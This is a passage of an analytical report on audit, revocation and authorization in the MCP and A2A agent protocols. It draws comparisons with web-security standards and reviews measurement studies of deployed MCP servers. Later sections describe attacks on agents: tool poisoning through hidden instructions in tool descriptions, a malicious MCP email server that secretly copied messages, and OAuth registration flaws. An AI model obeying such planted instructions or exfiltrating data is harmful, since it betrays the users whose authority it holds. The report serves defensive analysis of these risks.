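The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the four precisely. Laurie gives one reason why browser makers couldn't require DNSSEC the way they later required logging. In experiments, at least 4% of users could not receive DNSSEC records, often because of faults in their routers or restrictions on public networks. A browser that required the records would have failed for those users. The timestamps in Certificate Transparency avoid this problem because they arrive inside the certificate.

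Bucknall and colleagues chose cases that support their argument, and IPv6 is mainly meant to increase the supply of addresses, not to improve security. TLS 1.3 is a counterexample, since it spread quickly after 2018 because a few browser makers and hosting companies could upgrade both ends of many connections. It is also hard to tell how much each of the three changes helped HTTPS, because they happened within a few years of one another. Mandates alone don't seem to be enough, because the US government also required DNSSEC for its own domains from 2009 without making it common elsewhere.

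For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify servers, official software that warns users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large customers that insist on certification. Similar changes helped HTTPS, but these measures depend on the specification defining the security feature first. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have shown that MCP already has a security deficit, though separate studies have found flaws in many deployed servers.

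### Enforcement and the effect of process

Browser makers had the decisive power over certificates. They required logging and shorter lifetimes, but mostly declined to check for revocation as long as checking made their products slower or less reliable. CAs complied because they had no business without the browsers' trust. The payment card industry and the US government had some of the same influence over HTTPS. With OAuth, each issuer and each service decides for itself, and nobody has comparable power over all of them.

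The companies that make popular AI applications could take a similar role by refusing to connect to servers that keep accepting revoked tokens. Several of these companies are platinum members of the AAIF, so they would often be enforcing rules on their own partners. A card company would have more reason to be strict, because it bears some of the losses from fraud.

Adoption figures don't show whether the IETF's process made these mechanisms better. OCSP and DNSSEC both came out of IETF working groups and passed IETF review, and both disappointed. Certificate Transparency started as an individual draft from Google and succeeded, while the working group's revision of it went unused. These results are weak evidence against working groups, because Google also ran logs and controlled the most popular browser, so it could have made a mediocre specification succeed.

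The standards process might also have affected these protocols in ways that adoption figures don't measure. A review could have made a mechanism safer without increasing its adoption, and a badly worded rule could have done no harm because browser makers ignored it. The mechanisms also differ in age, cost and who benefits from them. A fair comparison would need two similar mechanisms written under different rules but enforced by the same company.

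## What the MCP and A2A specifications require on audit and revocation

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, requires checks on which server a token is for and whether it has expired, but it has no rule on revoking tokens. A server that keeps accepting revoked tokens therefore breaks no rule in MCP's own authorization text, although an AI company could refuse to connect to it.

MCP and A2A both use the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY as the IETF defined them in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks something optional. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. A developer who ignores a SHOULD can still claim to follow the specification.

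The A2A entries below on logging and tracing rely on Kang and Diponegoro's reading of version 1.0.1 (May 2026) in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026).

| Matter | MCP (28 July 2026) | A2A (1.0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the user | Authorization is OPTIONAL; with it, a token MUST accompany every request | The agent card describes how callers log in |
| Identity of the agent | Clients SHOULD send a name and version, which nobody verifies | Agent cards can carry a signature |
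| Consent | A person SHOULD be able to refuse a call | The remote agent can pause a task to ask for input |
| Logging | Clients SHOULD log tool use | No tamper-evident log |
| Tracing across companies | Optional trace ID, which MUST follow W3C's format | Optional Traceability extension |
| Token lifetime | SHOULD be short, with no figure | Depends on the login method |
| Cancellation | Servers SHOULD stop work, but MAY ignore the request in some cases | The caller can ask, with no guarantee |
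| Revocation | No rule | Depends on the login method |

### Identity and consent

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the authorization system optional, as the November 2025 version did. Remote servers that support authorization SHOULD follow MCP's form of OAuth, and the stricter requirements apply only to those that do. The MCP page on tools requires every server to "implement proper access controls" but doesn't define "proper". Servers on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT use the authorization system. They take credentials from their environment, typically a key in a settings file, and MCP doesn't limit how long the key lasts.

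If a developer adopts authorization, the client must send its token with every request, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server. An airline can therefore connect each call to a token, and usually to a customer.

Establishing which agent made the call is harder. The client fills in its own name and version, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on them for security. OAuth also gives each application a client ID, but the protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how one program on a user's computer can impersonate another by presenting the other program's public ID and collecting the login reply at a local address. The user sees the legitimate program's name on the consent screen, and the airline's log would presumably show the same name. Even when a client ID is accurate, it may identify only a product, so all 500 copies of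 a company's travel agent could appear in the log under the same ID.

Most of MCP's rules on consent are recommendations, including the general advice to confirm "sensitive operations", which is a SHOULD. One exception applies to servers that connect many applications to another company's service under a single fixed ID. Once the user has agreed, that company may skip its consent screen for later requests, even when a malicious application is behind them. MCP therefore requires the server to ask the user about each newly registered application.

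Permissions also tend to accumulate. MCP advises an application to start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call, but each new request SHOULD include the permissions the application already has. An agent that searches for flights, books one and then changes the seat could end up with a single token for all three. MCP warns that revoking a broad token interrupts everything that depends on it, and that a catch-all permission hides what the user intended each operation to do. A traveller who wants to stop the bookings but keep the searches needs a token issuer that can withdraw one permission at a time, which MCP does not require.

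### Rules borrowed from the IETF

The MCP authorization page lists ten standards it builds on. Eight are IETF documents, two of them still drafts, and the other two come from the OpenID Foundation. Much of what MCP requires on identity therefore came from older standards bodies.

One MCP rule can be traced to a formal analysis of OAuth. In 2016, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found several attacks on OAuth, including a mix-up between login services. Fett later co-wrote RFC 9207, an IETF standard that has the login service include its own name in its reply. MCP, which companies control, adopted this in July 2026, ten years after the research. A client must compare the name, if there is one, with the service it expected, and reject a mismatch. For now, the requirement for login services to include the name is only a SHOULD, though the maintainers expect to make it a MUST.

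MCP's list of standards omits the IETF's tools for revocation, RFC 7009 on revocation requests and RFC 7662 on token introspection. Another standard on the list has optional fields for their addresses, so a client can find out whether an issuer supports them, but MCP doesn't require issuers to offer them or servers to use them. A suitable IETF standard evidently does little for revocation unless a protocol requires it.

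### Logs and traces

MCP's main provision for auditors is that clients SHOULD "log tool usage for audit purposes". It doesn't specify what to record, how long to keep it or who may read it. The corresponding list of duties for servers doesn't mention logs, and the client often belongs to the company whose agent is under suspicion.

MCP also has a Logging feature, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks for removal. The project promised to keep it working for at least 12 months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its removal should have little effect on auditing, since it only lets a server send diagnostic messages to a client that asks for them. The recommended replacement for remote servers is OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for recording how a request moves through several systems.

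The July version also reserves a place in each message for a trace ID in W3C's standard format. In the specification's weather example, the value contains 32 characters that identify the whole job and 16 that identify the current step. If a travel app, an airline and a payment company all pass on and record the same trace ID, an auditor can search all three logs for it.

A shared trace ID is a fairly easy way to link separate records, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Passing it on is optional, and W3C's format allows a company to start a new one when a request enters its network. The ID is unsigned, so a dishonest agent could attach its calls to someone else's job. It also doesn't show who authorized the work.

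### The removal of sessions from MCP

Under the November 2025 version, a client and a remote server began with a handshake to agree on the protocol version and the features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in later requests. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that only servers whose developers chose to keep sessions issued these IDs.

Sessions were awkward for large services because a company running 20 copies of its server had to send every request in a session to the same copy or give all the copies access to shared session data. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in May that MCP would become stateless, meaning each request contains everything a server needs to process it. Any copy can now answer any request. Servers must not use earlier requests on the same connection to identify the caller.

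A log entry can now stand alone because each request carries the token, protocol version and client features. The Agentic AI Foundation complained that, with sessions, a company could not decide whether one call by one agent for one user was authorized without also reconstructing the session. Requests must also name the method and tool in their headers, so a company's gateway can record that an agent called `book_flight` without reading the message body.

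Records are harder to group without a session ID. Suppose a travel agent makes four calls to search for flights, create a basket, add a fare and pay. A session ID would have appeared on all four. Now the basket number links only the last three, and nothing connects the search to the purchase unless the agent adds a trace ID. If the agent is serving two travellers over one connection, their calls can alternate. Geordie AI, a security vendor, argues that monitoring "needs a new anchor" for this reason.

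The loss is modest, since a session ID applied to only one server and did not identify the person who authorized the work. A trace ID can follow a job from company to company, which matters more in a delegation chain. But it is optional, so an auditor will have one only if the developers chose to use it.

A2A still has something like a session, because all messages about a task share an identifier. An auditor can use this identifier to reconstruct a conversation that lasted several hours. It doesn't automatically appear in the MCP calls the remote agent makes to complete the task, so the A2A and MCP records also need a common trace ID.

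The July version of MCP also removed the ability to resume a broken response. If the connection drops while an agent is paying, the server must treat this as a cancellation, and the client must send the request again under a new ID. But the first payment may already have gone through. The log would then contain two payment requests, with nothing in the protocol to mark the second as a retry. A developer can avoid charging the traveller twice by allowing only one payment per basket.

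### Cancelling a task and withdrawing authority

Cancellation in MCP applies to a single request that is still in progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server SHOULD stop working on the request, but MAY ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or cannot stop.

In practice, whether a tool stops may depend on how its developer wrote it. The MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation* explains that this official toolkit does not force a tool to stop, so the tool has to check from time to time whether the client has cancelled. If it doesn't check, it can finish the booking, and the server then withholds the result. The client SHOULD also ignore any result that arrives late. A traveller who cancels just too late might therefore learn of the booking only from the airline's confirmation email or a card statement.

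The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol required clients to cancel longer jobs, called tasks, through a separate operation that returned the task's final state, so the traveller would at least have learned how the booking ended. Tasks have since moved out of the core protocol into an optional extension.

None of these steps affects the agent's token. Revoking the token, in turn, may not stop a job already in progress, because MCP requires the server to validate a token before it processes a request but not to check again while it works. A six-hour job that began a minute before the revocation could run to the end. To stop an agent completely, the traveller has to cancel every job in progress and withdraw every credential.

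### A revocation ten minutes into a job

Suppose a traveller authorizes agent A at minute 0, and A receives a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes. Agent A hands the hotel search to agent B, which obtains its own 60-minute token at minute 9. The traveller revokes the authority at minute 10.

Each agent makes one call every two seconds. A's token has 50 minutes left, enough for 1,500 calls, and B's has 59 minutes left, enough for 1,770. Self-contained tokens let the servers accept calls without checking with the issuers. If the servers don't check, the two agents can make 3,270 calls after the traveller has told them to stop.

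B has a separate token because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the token it received to another service it calls. The server needs a new token from that service's issuer. This helps auditing, because the second service might otherwise attribute the calls to the wrong party. But it makes revocation harder, because there are now two tokens to withdraw.

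The same page recommends "short-lived" tokens without giving a number. The table compares the 60-minute tokens with three alternatives:

| Arrangement | A's calls after revocation | B's calls after revocation | Requests to the issuer, per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, no checks | 1,500 | 1,770 | 1 |
| 5-minute tokens, no checks | Up to 150 | 120 | 12 |
| 60-minute tokens, check every 30 seconds | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | About 120 |
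| 60-minute tokens, check every call | 0 | 0 | About 1,800 |

With five-minute tokens, A can still make 150 calls after the revocation if it renewed its token just before. B's token, issued at minute 9, expires at minute 14.

Checking every call adds heavy load and delay at scale. For 100,000 agents, an issuer would answer 50,000 checks a second, compared with about 330 renewals a second for five-minute tokens. If each check took 50 milliseconds, an agent would spend 90 seconds of every hour waiting. Per-call checks also have the same privacy and outage problems as introspection. With five-minute tokens, agents could continue for a few minutes if the issuer went offline.

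A server could send fewer requests by checking only the most sensitive calls, such as payments. If one call in 300 is a payment, this takes six requests an hour, and the agent can no longer spend once the traveller revokes its authority. It could still search for hotels until its token expired, but that is much less serious.

The figures for B assume that B's issuer has a record that the authority came from the traveller and is notified of the withdrawal. Otherwise the issuer will keep renewing B's five-minute tokens and confirming at every check that they are active, so shorter tokens and more frequent checks will do little to stop B. MCP does not require the two tokens to be linked in this way, though some IETF drafts on agent authorization try to link them.

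### The Governance Gaps comparison

Kang and Diponegoro asked whether existing protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents judging whether a software design meets compliance rules. This question is broader than whether a traveller can stop an agent.

The paper draws on organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards to define six requirements: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, referring decisions to humans, and audit. It scores five protocols on their specifications as of June 2026. A protocol gets two points for fully meeting a requirement, one for partly meeting it and none otherwise, for a maximum of 12. The scores count only what a specification itself defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

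MCP and A2A scored one point each. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and ERC-8004, a proposal for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, shared the highest score of two. The fifth protocol, the Agent Network Protocol, scored zero. None of the five fully met any requirement, and none provided for voting, dissent or referring decisions to humans.

Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP a point for audit because it had sessions and structured results, but they found no tamper-evident log and no guarantee that anyone could replay what happened. Their finding about logs still holds for the July text. Part of their reason for giving the point disappeared within weeks, when the maintainers removed sessions, but the new trace fields probably still justify a partial score.

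A2A's zero for audit is harder to defend. Its tasks have identifiers, a status and results, and its Traceability extension adds IDs that link messages. If MCP gets credit for structured results, A2A should too. A2A's only point was for agent cards, as a partial form of membership.

Some of the paper's history is also wrong or inconsistent. It dates Google's donation of A2A to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but it took place in June 2025. It reports that nobody had proposed a governance extension after "6+ months" of A2A being public, but Bucknall and colleagues record that Google released A2A in April 2025, about 14 months before the paper. The paper also says that A2A's extension mechanism arrived only in May 2026, which would have given people about a month to propose anything. It doesn't explain how its authors searched for extensions.

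The main limitation for the traveller is that the six requirements don't include revocation. The closest is the power to remove a member from a group, but removing an agent from a discussion would not cancel its access to an airline. The traveller also doesn't need agents to vote. The totals are low mostly because MCP and A2A were not designed for committees of agents, so they aren't a general measure of the protocols' safety.

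### CHAP and other add-ons

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), which runs as an ordinary MCP server, is meant to supply some of these missing records. Arsalan Shahid calls it an open proposal in *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* (Agentic AI Foundation, October 2026).

CHAP has a mandatory core of seven methods that provide a shared workspace and a message log. People and agents join the workspace, where they create tasks, report progress and deliver results. A coordinating program adds every message it accepts to the log, which participants can read.

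Human approval can be added to a workspace by switching on an optional review profile, which is not part of the core. The profile lets a person approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. In Shahid's example, Alice rewrites the opening of an agent's reply to a customer, and the log stores her change and her reason, "Too apologetic for a routine update". An equivalent record for the traveller's $1,900 ticket would show who approved the fare and why.

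Signatures, verified identities and a log that reveals tampering are optional as well. If a system implements only the core, the company running the coordinator could alter the record, so the record is weak evidence in a dispute with that company. Another profile sends records to an outside transparency log, similar to the public logs used for certificates.

Neither MCP nor A2A requires CHAP, and its appearance on the foundation's blog does not make it a foundation standard. CHAP records only what passes through the workspace, so if an agent calls an airline directly, the log will not contain the call. A further profile can pause a workspace, but an airline unaware of the pause would still accept the agent's token.

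CHAP weakens one of Kang and Diponegoro's arguments. They thought MCP was structurally awkward for group decisions and expected extensions to A2A to handle those. Three months after their June cutoff, Shahid presented CHAP, which is built on MCP and can record a vote and the dissent from it.

Companies can make an add-on mandatory by contract. For example, a bank could require its suppliers to use CHAP with signatures turned on. Much like CHAP, the official extensions to MCP's authorization system are optional for developers.

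### The designers' case for leaving it to implementers

There were reasons to leave much of this open in MCP. The specification states that it uses a subset of existing standards to keep the protocol simple, and it puts the internal workings of the authorization server out of scope. A server that reports the weather does not need revocation within seconds, and a program on the user's own computer may not need a login at all. Detailed rules for every server would have discouraged developers from building small, harmless ones.

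Many companies also already have systems that issue tokens and record their use. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one MCP deployment may involve several services and organizations. A bank and an airline, for example, will want to keep their own systems, and they have different legal duties about what to store and for how long. A log that satisfied the bank's regulator might hold more personal data than the airline is allowed to keep.

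Others also argue that MCP is the wrong place for some of these decisions. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* observes that a token can be valid while a particular payment is still too risky. OAuth was not designed to judge each action. Xiong and colleagues likewise regard MCP as a necessary layer that needs controls in the host application, because a tool's description cannot show that using the tool is safe or authorized.

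Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* concludes that customers must still handle agent identity, delegation and audit themselves. Tigera sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the text of the specification largely supports it.

These arguments are stronger against requiring a particular mechanism than against requiring disclosure. The July version already requires servers to state, in milliseconds, how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh (five minutes in the specification's example). MCP could similarly require a server to state the longest time it might keep accepting a token after the user withdraws it. The weather service could state one hour and the payment service five seconds, and each could choose how to meet its limit. The host could then warn the traveller or refuse to connect, and an auditor could test whether the server meets its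 stated limit.

### From the text to working systems

Companies may not be using the current version. On the day the July version came out, the Agentic AI Foundation said that most enterprises were running the November 2025 version. The four main software toolkits supported the new version immediately, which should make upgrading easier, but many systems may keep their sessions for some time.

Companies and developers can also do more or less than the specification requires. A bank will probably log every call whatever MCP recommends, while a careless developer may accept tokens meant for another server even though MCP forbids it. The specification cannot show how many servers use authorization, how long their tokens last or whether anyone reads the logs.

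Some of this can be tested. A customer can revoke a token and then try to use it, and a researcher can do the same across many services. MCP's own conformance tests are less likely to cover revocation, because the specification has no clause on it.

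## Security studies and disputes in deployed MCP

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested how 119 MCP servers issue access tokens and found at least one security flaw in each. They did not test whether a server stops accepting a token after its owner revokes it. But both safety properties are weaker if a stranger can obtain a token in the traveller's name, because the traveller doesn't know there is anything to withdraw and the airline's log attributes the stranger's bookings to the traveller.

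### The number of servers

The figure of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added the entries in Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates by February 2026. Stein then removed duplicates, used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that clearly described their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

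Bucknall and colleagues used the larger number when they compared MCP's growth with the internet's. It is nearly four times the 19,388 servers Stein could verify, though even that is a lot for a protocol 15 months old. Both numbers count published servers rather than running systems, and a published server may have thousands of installations or none.

Stein found download figures for 3,854 of the servers. Companies' official servers accounted for fewer than 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so a flaw in one popular server may matter more than flaws in hundreds of obscure ones. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because they count installations and miss most servers that run on another company's machines.

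Zhou and colleagues studied those remote servers. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and sent each one MCP's opening message. 7,973 gave a valid reply. The researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

| How callers prove who they are | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They don't have to | 3,233 | 41% |
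| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |

MCP's detailed rules on tokens therefore apply to fewer than a third of the live remote servers in this scan. A server that requires no credentials cannot distinguish between callers, and there is no authorization to revoke. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone look up more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

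### Authorization from launch to July 2026

MCP did not require authentication when Anthropic launched it in November 2024, since developers mostly used it to connect programs on their own computers. The March 2025 revision added OAuth, but authorization remained "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

OAuth normally expects a developer to register an application with each service in advance. This doesn't suit MCP, because a traveller may want to connect an agent to an airline that has never heard of that agent. The March revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, an IETF standard from 2015. The application sends the airline its name and a redirect address, and immediately receives an ID. After the traveller logs in, their browser delivers a one-time code to the redirect address, and the application exchanges it for an access token.

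In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring applications to state which server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not collect tokens that worked elsewhere. In July, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed replacing dynamic registration as the default, arguing that it forced services to maintain an endlessly growing database of applications and to trust whatever each one said about itself.

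Under their alternative, the application's ID is a web address. During login, the airline fetches the document at that address, which lists the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. The airline can accept any application or only those from domains it trusts. Carleton and Parecki also pointed out that these IDs are "stable and auditable", whereas dynamic registration produces temporary ones. An auditor reading the airline's log would see an address on the travel company's own domain instead of an arbitrary string.

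The November 2025 revision recommended these client metadata documents and changed dynamic registration from recommended to optional. In July 2026 the project deprecated dynamic registration, so new software should avoid it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the core maintainers can remove it from the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, but they may keep it longer. Meanwhile it still needs maintenance, and the July 2026 revision also requires applications that use it to declare whether they run on the web or on the user's device.

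### The client-registration study

Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the scan, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers of this kind, because registering by hand with all the others would have taken too long. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login and seven that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls, which left 119 servers to test.

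The researchers connected to each server from an ordinary programming tool and recorded the login messages. Their software looked for missing protections and then sent altered requests, such as one to register an application with an untrusted redirect address. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have touched a real user's data.

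They found a registration flaw in 115 of the 119 servers, or 96.6%. On 114 of them, anyone could register an application with any redirect address. An attacker could register an application with their own address, then send the traveller a link to the airline's genuine login page. If the traveller approved the request, the airline would send the code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. Twelve servers accepted application IDs that nobody had registered.

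Other flaws were common. Since March 2025, MCP has required applications to use PKCE, a check that ties the one-time code to the application that started the login. But 81 of the servers allowed logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show users where the code would go.

Bucknall and colleagues apply the 96.6% too broadly when they cite it as a finding about remote servers that implement authorization. Every server in the test offered dynamic registration, but only 46% of the OAuth servers in the scan did. Leaving out servers behind company access controls may also have removed some of the better-protected ones. Zhou and colleagues make a related mistake when they cite dynamic registration on all 1,118 servers as evidence that developers default to it, because they had selected those servers for advertising it.

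The figure may also reflect the mechanism more than carelessness by 115 teams. A service that lets unknown applications register will accept unknown addresses unless its developers deliberately restrict them. Dynamic registration had gone through the IETF's process a decade earlier, but that did not make it safe where any application might connect to any server.

OAuth has a poor security record outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, researchers could weaken or bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples and tests differ, so the gap only suggests that MCP servers do worse.

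### The dispute over launching local servers

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a complaint about MCP servers that run on the user's computer. The AI application reads the command that starts each server from a settings file. MCP's official toolkits pass that command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can change the settings can run any program.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a systemic vulnerability and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were exposed. OX found several products that let outsiders influence the settings, and it ran commands on six live services. It asked Anthropic to change the toolkits to start only servers with an approved description, called a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026)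 dates OX's first warnings to November 2025.

Anthropic declined, answering that the behaviour was expected, that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that whoever builds the host application must keep untrusted input out of them. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, Anthropic changed only its guidance, to recommend caution. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning. A local server can already do whatever its user can, so a malicious one has control as soon as it starts, and the toolkits are not designed to contain it.

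ARMO, another security vendor, sided with Anthropic, arguing that common programming tools have launched commands from settings files for years, some with fewer safeguards than MCP, and that nobody called that a critical vulnerability. In November 2025, the MCP specification began asking applications to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

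OX's estimate of 200,000 installations is an upper limit, and OX sells protection against the problem. Its working examples are stronger evidence, because they show that several development teams didn't take the precautions Anthropic's answer relies on. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so careful developers can prevent the attack, but a default that is safe only when developers are careful will lead to many victims.

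The disruption the change would have caused was a serious objection to it. Bucknall and colleagues write that requiring manifests would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Every server author would have had to publish a manifest, and every application maker would have had to enforce the rule. OX advertised that its fix would reach all downstream software at once, which also meant that all of that software would have been disrupted together.

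According to SecurityWeek, OX's requests included an explicit opt-in for the dangerous behaviour. The maintainers could still have phased this in by announcing a date after which the toolkits would require it, much as they later gave at least a year's notice for dynamic registration.

The IETF might have reached the same decision, since its standard threat model also assumes that the computers at both ends are uncompromised. A working group could have ruled the complaint out of scope, but OX could then have appealed outside the group. MCP's rules do not allow such an appeal. Anthropic answered the complaint, although the AAIF was hosting MCP by the time OX published. The project does have a Security Interest Group, which Model Context Protocol describes as the first stop for security topics. The interest group examines reports and passes them to the group responsible, and its study of possible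 attacks covers auditability.

The local-server problem undermines both audit and revocation. A program started this way doesn't have to send MCP messages, so its actions may not appear in any MCP log. It may also be able to copy every key stored on the computer. Revoking one agent's token would then achieve little, because the traveller would have to replace all the keys.

### The Postmark package and the registry

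A server that a user installs normally can also be harmful. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, a service that sends email for companies. Its developer published 15 versions that earned people's trust, then added hidden code that sent a copy of every email to an outside server.

The MCP messages would have looked normal. A log would have accurately recorded that the agent asked to send an email and that the server sent it. To find the extra copy, someone would have had to read the new version's code or watch the computer's network traffic. Revocation would still have partly worked, because the account's owner could cancel the server's Postmark key, but only after learning that something was wrong.

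MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, offers limited protection against this. It relies on its community to report bad entries. Its developers postponed source code scanning to later versions, along with countermeasures against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. A scan on first listing would not have caught the Postmark server, since its early versions were clean. The registry would need to examine each update, and installed copies would need some way to detect that a version had been withdrawn. OX's manifests would not have helped either, unless someone reviewed the code behind them.

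Many servers are not listed in the official registry. Stein found that the registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February 2026. OX sent 11 MCP marketplaces a harmless test entry that imitated a malicious server, and nine accepted it.

### Speed and security

MCP's registration rules changed much faster than open standards bodies usually finish their standards. The table compares MCP's two disputes with earlier cases.

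| Objection | Raised | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: dynamic registration | July 2025 | New default, November 2025 | 4½ months |
| MCP: launching local servers | November 2025, according to Tech Newsday | New guidance, same design | Design unchanged |
| IETF: RSA key transport in TLS | March 2014 | Removal confirmed, April 2014; standard published, August 2018 | Weeks for the decision, about 4½ years for the standard |
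| IETF: OAuth mix-up attack | 2016 | Standard containing a fix, 2022 | About 6 years |
| W3C: missing methods for decentralized identifiers | 2021 | Overruled, June 2022 | About 9 months |

The TLS case shows that an open working group can settle an objection within weeks, even if the finished standard takes years. MCP publishes a dated revision every few months, and developers start building on it immediately, so both corrections and mistakes reach them sooner. For example, MCP recommended dynamic registration for eight months before it had a better default.

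MCP also moved quickly partly because it could reuse an existing IETF Internet-Draft on metadata documents. Aaron Parecki co-wrote both that draft and, with Paul Carleton, the MCP proposal. Parecki and Carleton acknowledged in the proposal that the draft might change and that few services used it apart from the social network Bluesky. A year after MCP adopted the method, the IETF had still not finished it. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) was at version 03 as a working group draft in November 2026. *Client Registration* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) tells developers to follow version 00, although Parecki and Smith had posted version 02 three weeks before MCP's July revision. Developers who follow MCP may therefore have to adjust their software when the IETF finishes the draft.

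The new text is better than the old, but it is much less clear that users are safer, because an attacker can choose which registration method to use. If the airline supports metadata documents but leaves dynamic registration on for older applications, the attacker can still register dynamically.

An attacker can publish a metadata document on a domain they control, and an airline that accepts every application will accept it. The traveller then has to notice the unfamiliar domain on the consent page. The method protects people best when the airline accepts only known domains, but this gives up some of the openness intended for MCP. Carleton and Parecki also did not solve the problem of one program on a user's computer impersonating another, and said their method was no better than dynamic registration in that respect.

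Zhou and colleagues published their study in May 2026, six months after the switch, but did not count how many servers had adopted the new method. The study also came too early to measure the effect of the July deprecation. Repeating the scan could show how many servers have closed the old route, and including servers without dynamic registration would show whether those servers are safer.

The two MCP objections differed in more than their merits. Carleton and Parecki brought a working prototype and a change that left existing software running. OX, an outsider to the project, asked for a change that would have broken existing software. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the outcome is what we would expect if maintainers put a high priority on not disrupting current users. If the maintainers had been required to answer objections, they might at least have explained publicly why a slower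 transition was unacceptable.

### Other explanations for the flaws

MCP's process is only one possible cause of the flaws in deployed servers. The protocol was about 18 months old when Zhou and colleagues published, and its authorization rules had changed several times. The researchers suggest that many developers built just enough for a login to work and left out the security checks. Web developers made similar mistakes with OAuth, even though they had far longer to learn it.

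The way people built servers also changed quickly. Stein found signs of AI coding tools in 6% of the new servers published in January 2025 and 62% of those published in February 2026. These tools might copy outdated examples or make fewer mistakes than a beginner, and Stein's data cannot show which. Either way, a comparison of early and late MCP servers would partly reflect changes in how people wrote them.

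Some attacks would work under almost any protocol. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 MCP servers. When such an attack succeeds, the user's own agent makes the harmful call with a valid token and is correctly logged as the caller. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, but note that human gullibility changes slowly, while companies replace their models every few months. An attack that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, or a different attack may start to work, without any change to MCP. Fewer successful attacks would therefore not show that the protocol had improved.

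Other weaknesses come from how developers handle identity after login. Zhou and colleagues cite a second study, which found that MCP servers commonly stored one caller's authorization and reused it for later calls, regardless of who made them. If an airline's server did this, a second agent could book with the traveller's authority, and the airline might keep accepting that authority after the traveller's own agent had stopped.

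Comparing MCP with A2A would help separate the effects of MCP's rules from the effects of the industry's youth, since many of the same companies use both. Zhou and colleagues left A2A for future work. They expect habits from MCP to influence A2A, so similar flaws there would be hard to interpret.

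## Agent proposals at the IETF and W3C, 2025 to 2026

The IETF may eventually produce an agent protocol, which would be a better comparison for MCP than A2A is because a different kind of body would have written it. On 23 July 2026, at a meeting in Vienna, the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session on whether to form a working group called agentproto. The IETF attendance list shows 368 people. Most of those who answered the polls wanted a working group, but most also thought its proposed scope was wrong.

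### From side meetings to Vienna

In July 2025, an IETF session that decides where new proposals should go considered `agent://`, a kind of address for AI agents. The session directed it to a Birds of a Feather (BoF) meeting that would not try to form a working group (Sparks, 2025, *Outcomes from the joint art and sec dispatch session @ IETF 123*). Williams (2025), in *Facilitating AI Agent-to-Agent Discovery Through Existing Internet Protocols*, requested another BoF, on using DNS to help agents find and authenticate one another. The IETF declined that request in September.

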